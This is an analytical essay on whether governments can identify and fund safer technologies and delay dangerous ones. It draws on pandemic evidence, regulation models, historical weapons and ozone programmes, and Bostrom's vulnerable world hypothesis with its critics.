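In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, an international research group, published a comparison of 177 countries and territories in *The Lancet*. They estimated how many people had caught the virus by September 2021 and what share of those infected had died, adjusting for differences such as the age of the population. Neither preparedness scores nor similar measures were clearly related to either outcome. Countries had fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another, or where corruption was lower. In richer countries, where vaccines were easier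 to get, trust and low corruption also went with higher vaccination rates.

The researchers calculated that if trust caused the difference, raising trust in other people everywhere to at least the Danish level would have prevented about 40% of infections. Doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. That trust was the cause is a big assumption, because people may trust one another more where life is going well. Most of the variation in infection rates also remained unexplained.

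These results count against the idea that a government can buy readiness, because the preparedness scores were based partly on laboratories, plans and trained staff, which are much of what a better-funded state would pay for. The results also support Caplan's suspicion, since trust is one of the rival explanations he listed. Bergh and Henrekson also mention trust as a possible reason some countries can support large governments without much harm to growth. If trust is the reason, a country might adopt Denmark's tax rates without getting Denmark's results.

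Trust matters more for some protections than for others. Masks and vaccines work only if millions of people use them. A rule limiting which experiments a high-security laboratory may do concerns a few hundred people, so competent inspectors could enforce it even where most citizens distrust the government. The pandemic evidence is therefore more relevant to a state's ability to use a defensive technology than to its ability to delay a dangerous one.

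Lindsey considers the pandemic a failure of state capacity, noting that the United States and western Europe failed to contain the virus while several poorer countries in East Asia did much better. Caplan, in Bet On It's *Commentary on State Capacity and State Priorities*, blames bad choices. He asks why no government paid volunteers to join large infection experiments, which might have produced answers sooner. He says politicians who could agree to waste trillions of dollars could also have agreed to suspend the ethical rules against such experiments.

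Both are right about some of what happened. We can tell a failure of capacity from a bad choice by checking whether the government had decided to act. American officials never decided to run the experiments Caplan wanted, so the lack of experiments is not evidence about whether they could have run them. They did want a working test for the virus. But in February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, sent laboratories around the country test kits that gave unreliable results, and weeks passed before most of those laboratories could test anyone. That was a failure of capacity in a well-funded agency with a clear aim. The slow start to vaccinations after Operation Warp Speed had delivered the vaccines was also a failure of capacity.

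### California's railway

California shows that a wealthy state can lack competence. Its economy is slightly larger than Japan's. In 2008 its voters approved almost $10 billion in bonds for a high-speed railway that was supposed to connect Los Angeles and San Francisco by 2020 for around $33 billion. By 2024 the upper cost estimate was about $128 billion, and the line has yet to carry a passenger. Taiwan also struggled with land purchases, environmental approvals and cost overruns, but opened its high-speed line in 2007.

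Caplan could object that Californians may not have wanted the railway very much. But they voted for it, and the state has spent billions of dollars on it, so the decision is on record and the failure lies in carrying it out. (Whether it was a wise decision is a separate matter. Cowen says that people with his views are prone to endorse this very railway, and that it may be a mistake.)

The state has had similar trouble with water. It has spent decades planning to carry water under the delta where the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet. One environmental review ran to more than 20,000 pages. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration then replaced the plan for two tunnels with a plan for one, and the process started again. The planning budget for 2021 to 2024 alone was over $340 million. Several state and federal bodies share responsibility for the delta, so it is hard to say who could settle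 the matter.

More money would not have solved these problems. Lindsey traces them to reforms of the 1960s and 1970s, when campaigners who had seen officials build motorways through neighbourhoods gave the public more ways to challenge the government, including through California's Environmental Quality Act. Each hearing or lawsuit may be reasonable, but together they let a determined opponent delay almost anything. Lindsey adds that the process favours well-organised industries, which can afford lawyers and technical experts. A company trying to delay a new safety rule would have the same advantage.

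A federal government that passed Shulman and Thornley's package could run into the same difficulty. Its wastewater network would need the cooperation of thousands of local utilities, and new vaccine factories would need permits. But people who want to delay dangerous technology may welcome procedures that slow everything down.

Such procedures also slow protective work. Builders finished a high-security laboratory for Boston University in 2008, but lawsuits and repeated safety reviews helped keep its scientists from starting work on the most dangerous pathogens for about a decade. The delay postponed both the risk that one of those pathogens would escape and the laboratory's research on treatments and vaccines for diseases such as Ebola. A government practising DTD would have needed officials who could weigh that risk against the value of the research and make a lasting decision.

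## Can governments identify safer technologies, and do they fund them?

The officials who argued over the Boston laboratory at least knew which diseases its scientists wanted to study. A government practising differential technological development also has to judge technologies before they are fully invented, and well-informed people disagree about many of them.

### Technologies that people classify in opposite ways

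Nielsen's five examples include a second-strike capability, which is a nuclear force that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. Such a force can devastate a country, but its purpose is to stop anyone from using nuclear weapons. He thinks its classification depends on the owner's institutions and military doctrine, and on how easily the owner could use it to strike first. Another example is the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It would have protected Americans from incoming missiles, but it might also have made an American attack more likely or provoked the Soviet Union into doing something rash.

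Some people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, because they could help humans keep up with advanced AI. Others say they are obviously dangerous, because a company or government could use them to influence what people think. He considers vaccines clearly protective on balance, although an army could vaccinate its own side before spreading a disease. He also discusses geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms that would let one person change the climate drastically, while others see geoengineering as a defence against global warming. The climate scientist Alan Robock has identified many risks, including disruption of the Indian monsoon.

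Research could settle some of these disagreements. Better climate models might show what would happen to the monsoon, for example. But no experiment can show whether a missile shield would make a future president more aggressive.

Opinions about which technologies are protective can change, and the 2002 paper in which Bostrom named DTD is an example. It recommended developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, early. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the wait for defences against destructive nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would count work on it as DTD. In 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and he wonders how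 much such worries determine what people consider protective. Bostrom also recommended surveillance, which could help enforce regulations but is seen by many people as a tool of tyranny. A government that had funded his recommendations would have spent heavily on more capable AI for the sake of safety.

Who does the research can matter as well. Bostrom considered work that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral, but he thought it was good if a responsible country did it and gained an advantage over potential enemies. Nearly every government considers itself responsible, so two rivals could both sincerely apply this rule and end up in an arms race.

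Nielsen doesn't abandon DTD, but he recommends that funders get independent opinions from different kinds of people and regularly reconsider their classifications.

### When foresight is good enough

Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects well enough to act. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, repeats this conclusion. In a chapter partly based on their work, co-author Anders Sandberg explains when this is possible.

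He argues that dangers are easier to foresee when they follow from a technology's defining features. Physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Anyone can likewise foresee the risk of an experiment designed to make a virus more transmissible. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, since people can extrapolate from earlier versions, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to see its effects and respond, as happened with cars.

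Sandberg also gives examples of failure. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that did not reflect radar. Military censors had a strong incentive to recognise a military technology, but they saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop stealth bombers.

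These failures are related to the Collingridge dilemma. People can influence a technology most easily when it is new, but by the time they understand its effects, it may be too well established to change. Sandberg's conditions help mainly with technologies that resemble something familiar, and less with general-purpose technologies, whose effects he considers unpredictable.

Encryption is a favourable case. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption that protects bank payments and private messages today, and mathematicians have known this since 1994. In 2016 the American standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers to propose methods that such a computer could not break. It published the first three finished standards in August 2024, before anyone had built such a computer. The danger was specific, the new methods addressed it directly, and experts could test proposals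 by trying to break them. The work also needed far less public money than a weapons programme.

Officials who ask only whether a technology is defensive may fund one that few people can afford to use, even if they classify it correctly. In a forum discussion, Tabarrok points out that if an attacker can infect people for $5 each, a useful defence might need to be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents.

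*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* includes a simple model in which governments don't need to identify safer technologies at all. Large organisations build defences using the latest science, while small, dangerous groups are T years behind. If science advances at a rate g, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is proportional to

(1 + g)^T,

so faster science of every kind favours defence. At 2% a year and a lag of twenty years, the ratio is about 1.49 times what it would be without growth. The advantage shrinks if AI gives small groups quick access to some of the new discoveries. With access to half of them, the figure falls to about 1.20. The model also assumes that large organisations are the defenders, which is a poor description of a government that runs its own weapons programme.

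### Waiting for evidence

A government that can't tell whether a technology is dangerous can let people adopt it gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) analyses how slow adoption should be.

In one model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as AI spreading disinformation or disrupting production through cyberattacks. Sectors that can then return to the old technology do so, but some are stuck with the new one and its damage, which is greater the more capable the technology is.

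Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a rate λ, so each year without one makes people more optimistic. If μ is the probability that a disaster will eventually happen, then until it does, μ changes at the rate

−λμ(1 − μ).

Suppose the new technology suits every sector equally well. A sector should adopt it when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

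Here Q is the quality of a technology and g is its growth rate, with N for new and O for old. η is the chance that a sector can't switch back, δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the extra output from adopting now. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck after a disaster, which is the old technology's lost output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces.

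Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the initial probability of disaster is 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after twenty years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 4%. Their formula gives the following results as long as no disaster occurs.

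| Years since the start | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Best share of sectors using a technology that improves 2.6% a year | Same, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 77% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts very slowly and then accelerates. After the early years, it should also be slower for the technology that improves faster, even though that technology offers more. Its damage would grow faster too, and the benefits lost to a few years' delay are small compared with the value of future output. This result depends on the damage being large; if it is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

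Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, γ. A tax on using the new technology could correct this if it equalled

μλη(δ − γ)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)

in each sector. The government would have to know how much damage each sector could do and how much of it the firms would bear themselves. A single tax for the whole economy requires less information, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is a social media company that profits from disinformation while democracy suffers. It would adopt early under any uniform tax that let other sectors adopt. They show that the government can improve on an unregulated market by banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough, and letting the others choose. They call this a regulatory sandbox, and compare it with the European Union's proposal to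 apply stricter rules to high-risk uses of AI.

A government using this approach needs to know roughly where the damage would be worst, but not whether a disaster will happen. This is more realistic than expecting officials to predict the future of a whole technology, but it is still difficult. The numbers behind the forty- and sixty-year paths are illustrative guesses.

The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. If a side effect appears only when millions of people use a product, people will learn very little about it by waiting while only a handful use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both through use and over time. Wider use produces information but may be impossible to reverse, while waiting delays the benefits.

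Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how much a firm may use or develop the technology at each date, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would proceed if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows. The firm may know more and is free to go more slowly. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result, whatever else the firm knows and however much its interests differ from society's, within the range their model allows. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, this is also the only policy with that worst-case result that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The result still holds if waiting gives people time to develop vaccines or safety measures, which gives the regulator another reason to wait.

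Other economists prefer different rules. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes on harm fall short when developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what they believe. They propose that the regulator decide whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must first test it in a controlled experiment, then approve or withdraw it based on the results. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability doesn't require officials to predict anything, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, and there might be nobody left to sue it. Liability can also discourage useful inventions. In a separate paper on AI adoption, Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's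 finding that patents for medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

### Why governments may choose badly

These models generally assume that the regulator shares society's interests. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that real governments have other incentives. Politicians are short-sighted because voters judge them on recent events and people not yet born can't vote. Military competition also gives states reasons to advance the most dangerous uses of a technology. Small organised groups can win policies that benefit them at everyone else's expense.

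Tabarrok gives the example of farm subsidies. Economists have known for centuries that they are wasteful, he says, but almost every country has large ones because they benefit a small and politically active group. He concludes that even if officials knew which technologies were dangerous, getting governments to act on that knowledge would be the harder task. The example fits DTD well, since the people who would benefit from protection against a future catastrophe are scattered and mostly unaware of it, while a defence contractor knows which budget line it depends on. It is weaker evidence that governments are bound to behave this way, since New Zealand abolished most of its farm subsidies in the 1980s and its farmers now receive very little support.

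In the comments, Tabarrok accepted that his argument describes what governments do by default, and that people who campaign for a specific rule are trying to change that default. But he thinks such campaigns can backfire. American environmentalists won the legal powers they wanted in the National Environmental Policy Act, and others then used those powers for purposes the environmentalists had not intended. He also worries that arguments for fearing AI support many bad policies besides the one a campaigner wants.

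His preferred alternative is to leave decisions about technology to individuals and organisations, who face competition and whose mistakes matter less because others decide differently. This is a good argument for funding protection from many sources. It is much weaker for restraint, because of what Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that twenty laboratories could each release a dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

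1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The same arithmetic helps protective projects. If each of twenty funders has only a 5% chance of recognising a project's value, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fund it. A government can therefore be useful as one funder among many, but it may need authority over everyone to prevent a release.

Companies also have some of the incentives Tabarrok attributes to governments. They compete, they answer to impatient investors, and they lobby. Military rivalry distinguishes states from companies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model competition between states and find that a state that is behind will sometimes hold back from using a risky technology until it catches up. It does so if the rivalry is moderate or if the state isn't very capable. Where rivals are more hostile, a government may not be willing to follow Acemoglu and Lensman's recommendation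 to wait.

### Research budgets and defence

Research budgets give some indication of how strong military incentives are. The American government's 2025 budget request included about $200 billion for research and development, of which about 46% was for the Department of Defense. Adding nuclear weapons research at the Department of Energy brings defence's share close to half. Other rich countries devote a much smaller share to defence. It is roughly a sixth in South Korea, a tenth in Britain, and 5% or less in Germany, Japan and the European Union as a whole, although European governments have been rearming since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

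The American share is not inevitable, and high taxation doesn't explain it, since most of the European countries collect a larger part of national income in tax. Many of them also rely on American military protection, which lets them leave expensive weapons research to others.

Not all defence research is dangerous, either. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, promised Moderna up to $25 million in 2013 to develop messenger RNA medicines, years before Covid-19. Its Safe Genes programme funds research on ways to control and reverse gene editing. But the civilian NIH helped fund experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. The experiments were meant to show which natural mutations to watch for, but critics feared that the results would help someone start a pandemic. The share of research funding that goes to defence is therefore only a rough guide to how much research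 is dangerous.

### Two weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project shows what a capable government can do when it considers a dangerous technology essential. The US Army took charge in 1942, and American scientists tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of that year, over $30 billion in today's money. About 4% went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb. Most of the rest paid for huge factories in Tennessee and Washington State that produced uranium and plutonium.

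Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more. If so, the government did the reverse of differential technological development. Its leaders had a serious reason, the fear that Germany would build the bomb first. But by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and very few of his colleagues followed him. The government had by then spent most of the money and was also at war with Japan.

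Safety devices for nuclear weapons came much later. In the 1960s the United States began to fit electronic locks that require a code to arm a bomb. Sandberg notes that many in the military resented them, that installation took years, and that officers may have set some codes to all zeros. A government can fund a safety technology and still fail to get its own employees to use it.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of such weapons. Soon afterwards it secretly expanded its programme under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which supposedly made vaccines and other medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that spending reached nearly $1 billion in 1990. The figure is hard to check because the budget was secret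 and Soviet prices don't convert well into dollars.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

The Soviet Union proposed the global campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. According to Alibek, it also prepared smallpox as a weapon, which became more attractive after eradication, when countries stopped vaccinating. Soviet scientists clearly understood the difference between the vaccine and the weapon, but their government wanted both, so better advice about which was safer would have changed little.

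The Soviet programme also shows why faster science doesn't necessarily favour defence. The attackers belonged to a large organisation with access to advanced research, and other countries' defences were weaker because they didn't know the programme existed.

### Cancelled vaccines

Governments can also stop protective work that their predecessors started. In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled about $766 million in awards to Moderna for vaccines against influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. On 5 August it announced that it would wind down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, funded by the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which prepares for health emergencies. A few contracts near completion could continue.

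The department's secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that messenger RNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as Covid-19 and influenza, and that the money would go to safer and broader vaccines. The administration had already announced a programme of about $500 million for vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses, an older method.

Many vaccine scientists rejected his reasoning. Messenger RNA vaccines prevent infection less well as a virus changes, but they greatly reduced deaths from Covid-19. Manufacturers can also adapt them to a new virus within weeks, which is their main attraction for preparedness. Inactivated vaccines may eventually prove better against some influenza strains, and a government could sensibly have funded both methods.

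In cancelling the awards, officials made a disputed judgement about which technology was safer, and a change of government was enough to undo years of planning. Money was not the obstacle, since the cancelled awards came to about 0.02% of annual federal spending. Other funders can sometimes take over. When Congress stopped federal funding in 1996 for research that destroys human embryos, private funders carried on, and several states later paid for stem cell research. But firms have little reason to pay for vaccines against a pandemic that hasn't happened.

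### Replacing ozone-destroying chemicals

The search for alternatives to CFCs went better, and it depended more on public action than Du Pont's early research suggests. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Du Pont began looking for substitutes, and the United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. Political pressure then eased, and around 1980 Du Pont largely stopped searching because it saw no market for more expensive substitutes.

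In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, a publicly funded institute, reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer. Du Pont resumed its research and said it could produce substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to stop. From 1990 the United States also taxed ozone-destroying chemicals, starting at $1.37 per pound for the most common ones. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion to help poorer ones switch to substitutes.

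With CFCs, governments met most of the conditions for success that Sandberg describes. The harm came directly from a known chemical reaction, scientists could measure the ozone layer, and firms could build on existing refrigeration technology. Organised interests also switched to supporting a ban, because it would help the large companies best placed to sell the alternatives.

Even so, governments didn't fully foresee the effects of the substitutes. Many of them, known as HFCs, don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well. The switch was still worth making, because the ozone layer is recovering and CFCs also warm the climate.

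Public research found the problem, but governments got the substitutes mainly by regulating and taxing the chemicals they wanted to replace. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for dirty technology, although the research subsidy here was small. Governments spent more on solar power, paying for research and then for installations over several decades. The price of a solar panel fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total number sold, so ten doublings cut it to about a tenth. In both cases the safer product replaced something people already wanted to buy.

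### The mix in an extra dollar

Four well-known cases can't show how governments usually behave. People remember the Manhattan Project because it was extraordinary, and a list like this would probably omit an unnecessary safety programme that a government quietly funded for twenty years. Budgets provide a broader test.

In the earlier invented example, public research improved the balance as long as the state funded fewer than 20 units of dangerous work for each protective one. Suppose, very harshly, that all of the Pentagon's roughly $93 billion of research is dangerous. If only BARDA's research, at about $1 billion a year, is protective, the ratio is 93 to 1 and public money makes the balance worse. If the $6.6 billion budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that studies infections, also counts as protective, the ratio is about 12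 to 1 and public money improves the balance. The result therefore depends on how one classifies NIAID. Some of its research helps people design vaccines, some concerns long-established diseases such as HIV, and some, like the ferret experiments, could help an attacker.

These ratios describe average spending, but a tax rise would fund additional spending, which may be divided differently. In the United States, extra research money has gone to different fields in different periods. During the military build-up of the 1980s, most of the growth in federal research funding went to defence, whose share rose from about half in 1980 to about two thirds in 1987. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the NIH budget from $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion. Both increases reflected what worried or attracted politicians at the time rather than a plan to make technology safer.

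Spending on protection can rise just as quickly after a scare. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. NIAID's spending on defence against biological weapons rose from roughly $50 million that year to well over $1 billion in 2003. The money paid for new vaccines and treatments, and for more laboratories where scientists could handle dangerous pathogens. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army biodefence laboratory. If the FBI was right, the attack that persuaded Congress to fund this protective research came from inside a protective research programme. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

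## Could a stronger state become the greater danger?

If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, a single scientist with access to a good laboratory killed five people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks how civilisation could survive an invention that let such a person kill millions. He concludes that in some cases it would need extremely effective policing and an authority able to overrule national governments. His critics reply that institutions this powerful might be more dangerous than the inventions.

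### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main illustration is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard didn't know this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. A government could have banned nuclear physics and confiscated glass and batteries,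 but scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered the method and some people would have hidden their materials. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. Governments can't watch people closely enough to prevent practically every serious crime. No authority can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Motives vary widely, and while many people and governments act from self-interest, a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom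 defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, which is a lower threshold than existential risk.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city and police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people would lower this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because some technologies might need just one attacker. He also recommends differential technological development, but it can't solve the problem alone if the protection is much harder to invent than the weapon.

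The hypothesis also covers dangers that don't come from lone attackers.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | What could contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass and batteries | Very effective policing, with global governance to bring in reluctant countries |
| Powerful states gain by using a destructive weapon | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Global governance |
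| Many people each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Global governance and ordinary enforcement |
| Careful people set off a disaster by bad luck | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

Stronger governments might make war between states worse. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars depended on the modern state's ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda.

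### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that watching the whole world this way would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Rich countries already collect about a third of GDP in tax, so they could afford such a system.

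He doesn't recommend building it. He concludes that the hypothesis gives people a "pro tanto" reason to support stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He doesn't claim that it is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He leaves the overall verdict open and says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known.

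He suggests starting with modest measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories, licences for amateur gene editing, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own machines. A competent government with an ordinary budget could do all of this. But he warns that each measure would cover only some dangers, and that much stronger policing and global governance may be the only general protection.

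Waiting for a black ball to appear before building that protection might not work, because a surveillance system would take years to set up and instructions for a weapon could spread within hours. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. The designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system operates, and by showing each official only the information he needs. Bostrom adds that a careful project in calm times might even make tyranny less likely, by preventing a hasty one after an attack.

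Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. The lack of data doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, because a black ball could arrive without any earlier trend. But it does make it hard to say how much weight the argument deserves, since that depends on a probability nobody knows how to estimate.

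### A libertarian's worry

In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) sets out an argument against libertarianism that he finds hard to answer, though he had long believed there were no very strong ones. He argues that technologies tend to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can use almost all of them to do harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything at little cost, and somebody among the eight billion people alive will want to.

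Huemer has in mind a state that monitors everyone at all times, government officials above all. He does not defend censorship or concentration camps, and he says he chose the title to attract readers. He considers two gentler options. The first is for governments to restrict only the most dangerous technologies. This has worked so far because there are few of them, but people may not foresee every weapon. The second is for inventors to build defences, but attacking is usually cheaper. He recalls that the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviet Union that if it built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. Huemer ends by leaving a blank space and asking readers to fill it with a better alternative.

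Several readers replied that states have killed far more people than individuals have. Huemer agreed that governments create existential risks. But he would expect humanity to go extinct within a year if every individual could destroy it, and to last many times longer if only the largest governments could. Almost everyone wants the species to survive, so a large group is much less likely to choose extinction than its strangest member is.

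This is a good argument for keeping such power away from individuals, but it assumes that a large group makes the decision. Huemer himself notes that an American president has the legal authority to launch a nuclear first strike at any time and for any reason. Another reader pointed out that if tyranny saved 100 trillion future lives but made each of them half as good, half of their value would still be lost. Keeping half is better than keeping none, but a society that accepted tyranny would have lost the other half needlessly if no black ball ever came.

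### When the cure is a world government

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. In the extracts he published as *What the Future Holds*, he says the best thing about these regimes is how briefly the main ones lasted. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Succession was a weak point because the next leader might not share the founder's zeal.

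Caplan worries that a future regime could escape this weakness. Medicine might keep a dictator alive much longer, and better surveillance might expose disloyal colleagues before they rose to power. A world government would also remove foreign rivals, along with the free and prosperous neighbours whose example makes people doubt what their rulers tell them. He estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more (quoted in Econlib, 2008). In the chapter he lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains.

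His numbers are guesses, as he says, but they allow a rough comparison with Bostrom's worry. Let P be the chance that technology devastates civilisation without a world government, E the share of that danger which a world government would remove, and D the chance of lasting tyranny that it would add. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a world government is worth having only if

P × E > D.

On Caplan's figures, D is about 25 percentage points. For P, one could start with the 17% per century from Ord's estimates. If that rate held for ten centuries, which is a pessimistic assumption, P would be about 84%. A world government would then have to remove at least 30% of the danger to be worthwhile. If P were 20%, even a world government that removed all of the danger would not be worthwhile.

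Lasting tyranny can count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, because humanity would lose most of what it might have become. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on Ord's category of an "enforced" dystopia, from which people cannot recover. But several unlikely things would have to happen to bring one about. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then secure its position. In the discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, one participant doubts that any regime could last a hundred generations, and another replies that rulers might use genetic engineering to make people docile.

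### Could inventors supply the antidotes?

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) accepts that the urn may contain black balls but denies that a powerful world government would make people safer. He argues that most dangerous technologies have several possible antidotes. Surveillance of laboratories might stop an engineered virus, but so might cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems. He infers that many people should invent many things at once, so that the antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or with it.

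His simplest example is an urn with one black ball and one antidote. Someone who draws them one at a time has an even chance of getting the antidote first, whereas someone who draws both together is safe. The benefit almost disappears in a larger urn. With n balls, drawn k at a time, the chance that a particular antidote arrives no later than its black ball is

1/2 + (k − 1) / (2(n − 1)).

For a billion inventions drawn a million at a time, this is 50.05%. The number of antidotes matters much more. If any one of m antidotes would be enough, the chance that at least one arrives before the danger is m/(m + 1), or 90% when there are nine. But with ten separate dangers and nine antidotes for each, the chance of having an antidote in time for all ten would be only about 35%. A society that has to draw at random would therefore be in serious trouble, which is a reason to look for ways to choose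 the order of inventions.

Tabarrok also calculates that if humanity has made about a billion inventions without disaster, there would have been about a 50% chance of that record even if every 100,000 inventions carried a 0.007% chance of catastrophe. He projects that people might make three billion inventions a year by 2200. At that level of risk, they would have a 12% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a single year. The real risk could be far lower, but the lack of past disasters isn't enough to establish that.

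His case against the world government is stronger. States caused most of the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A government that had to prevent dangerous inventions for ever could never give up power, so it would have a reason to crush its opponents and to suppress harmless inventions that might enrich a rival group. It would also want the best weapons. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case a country tried to break away.

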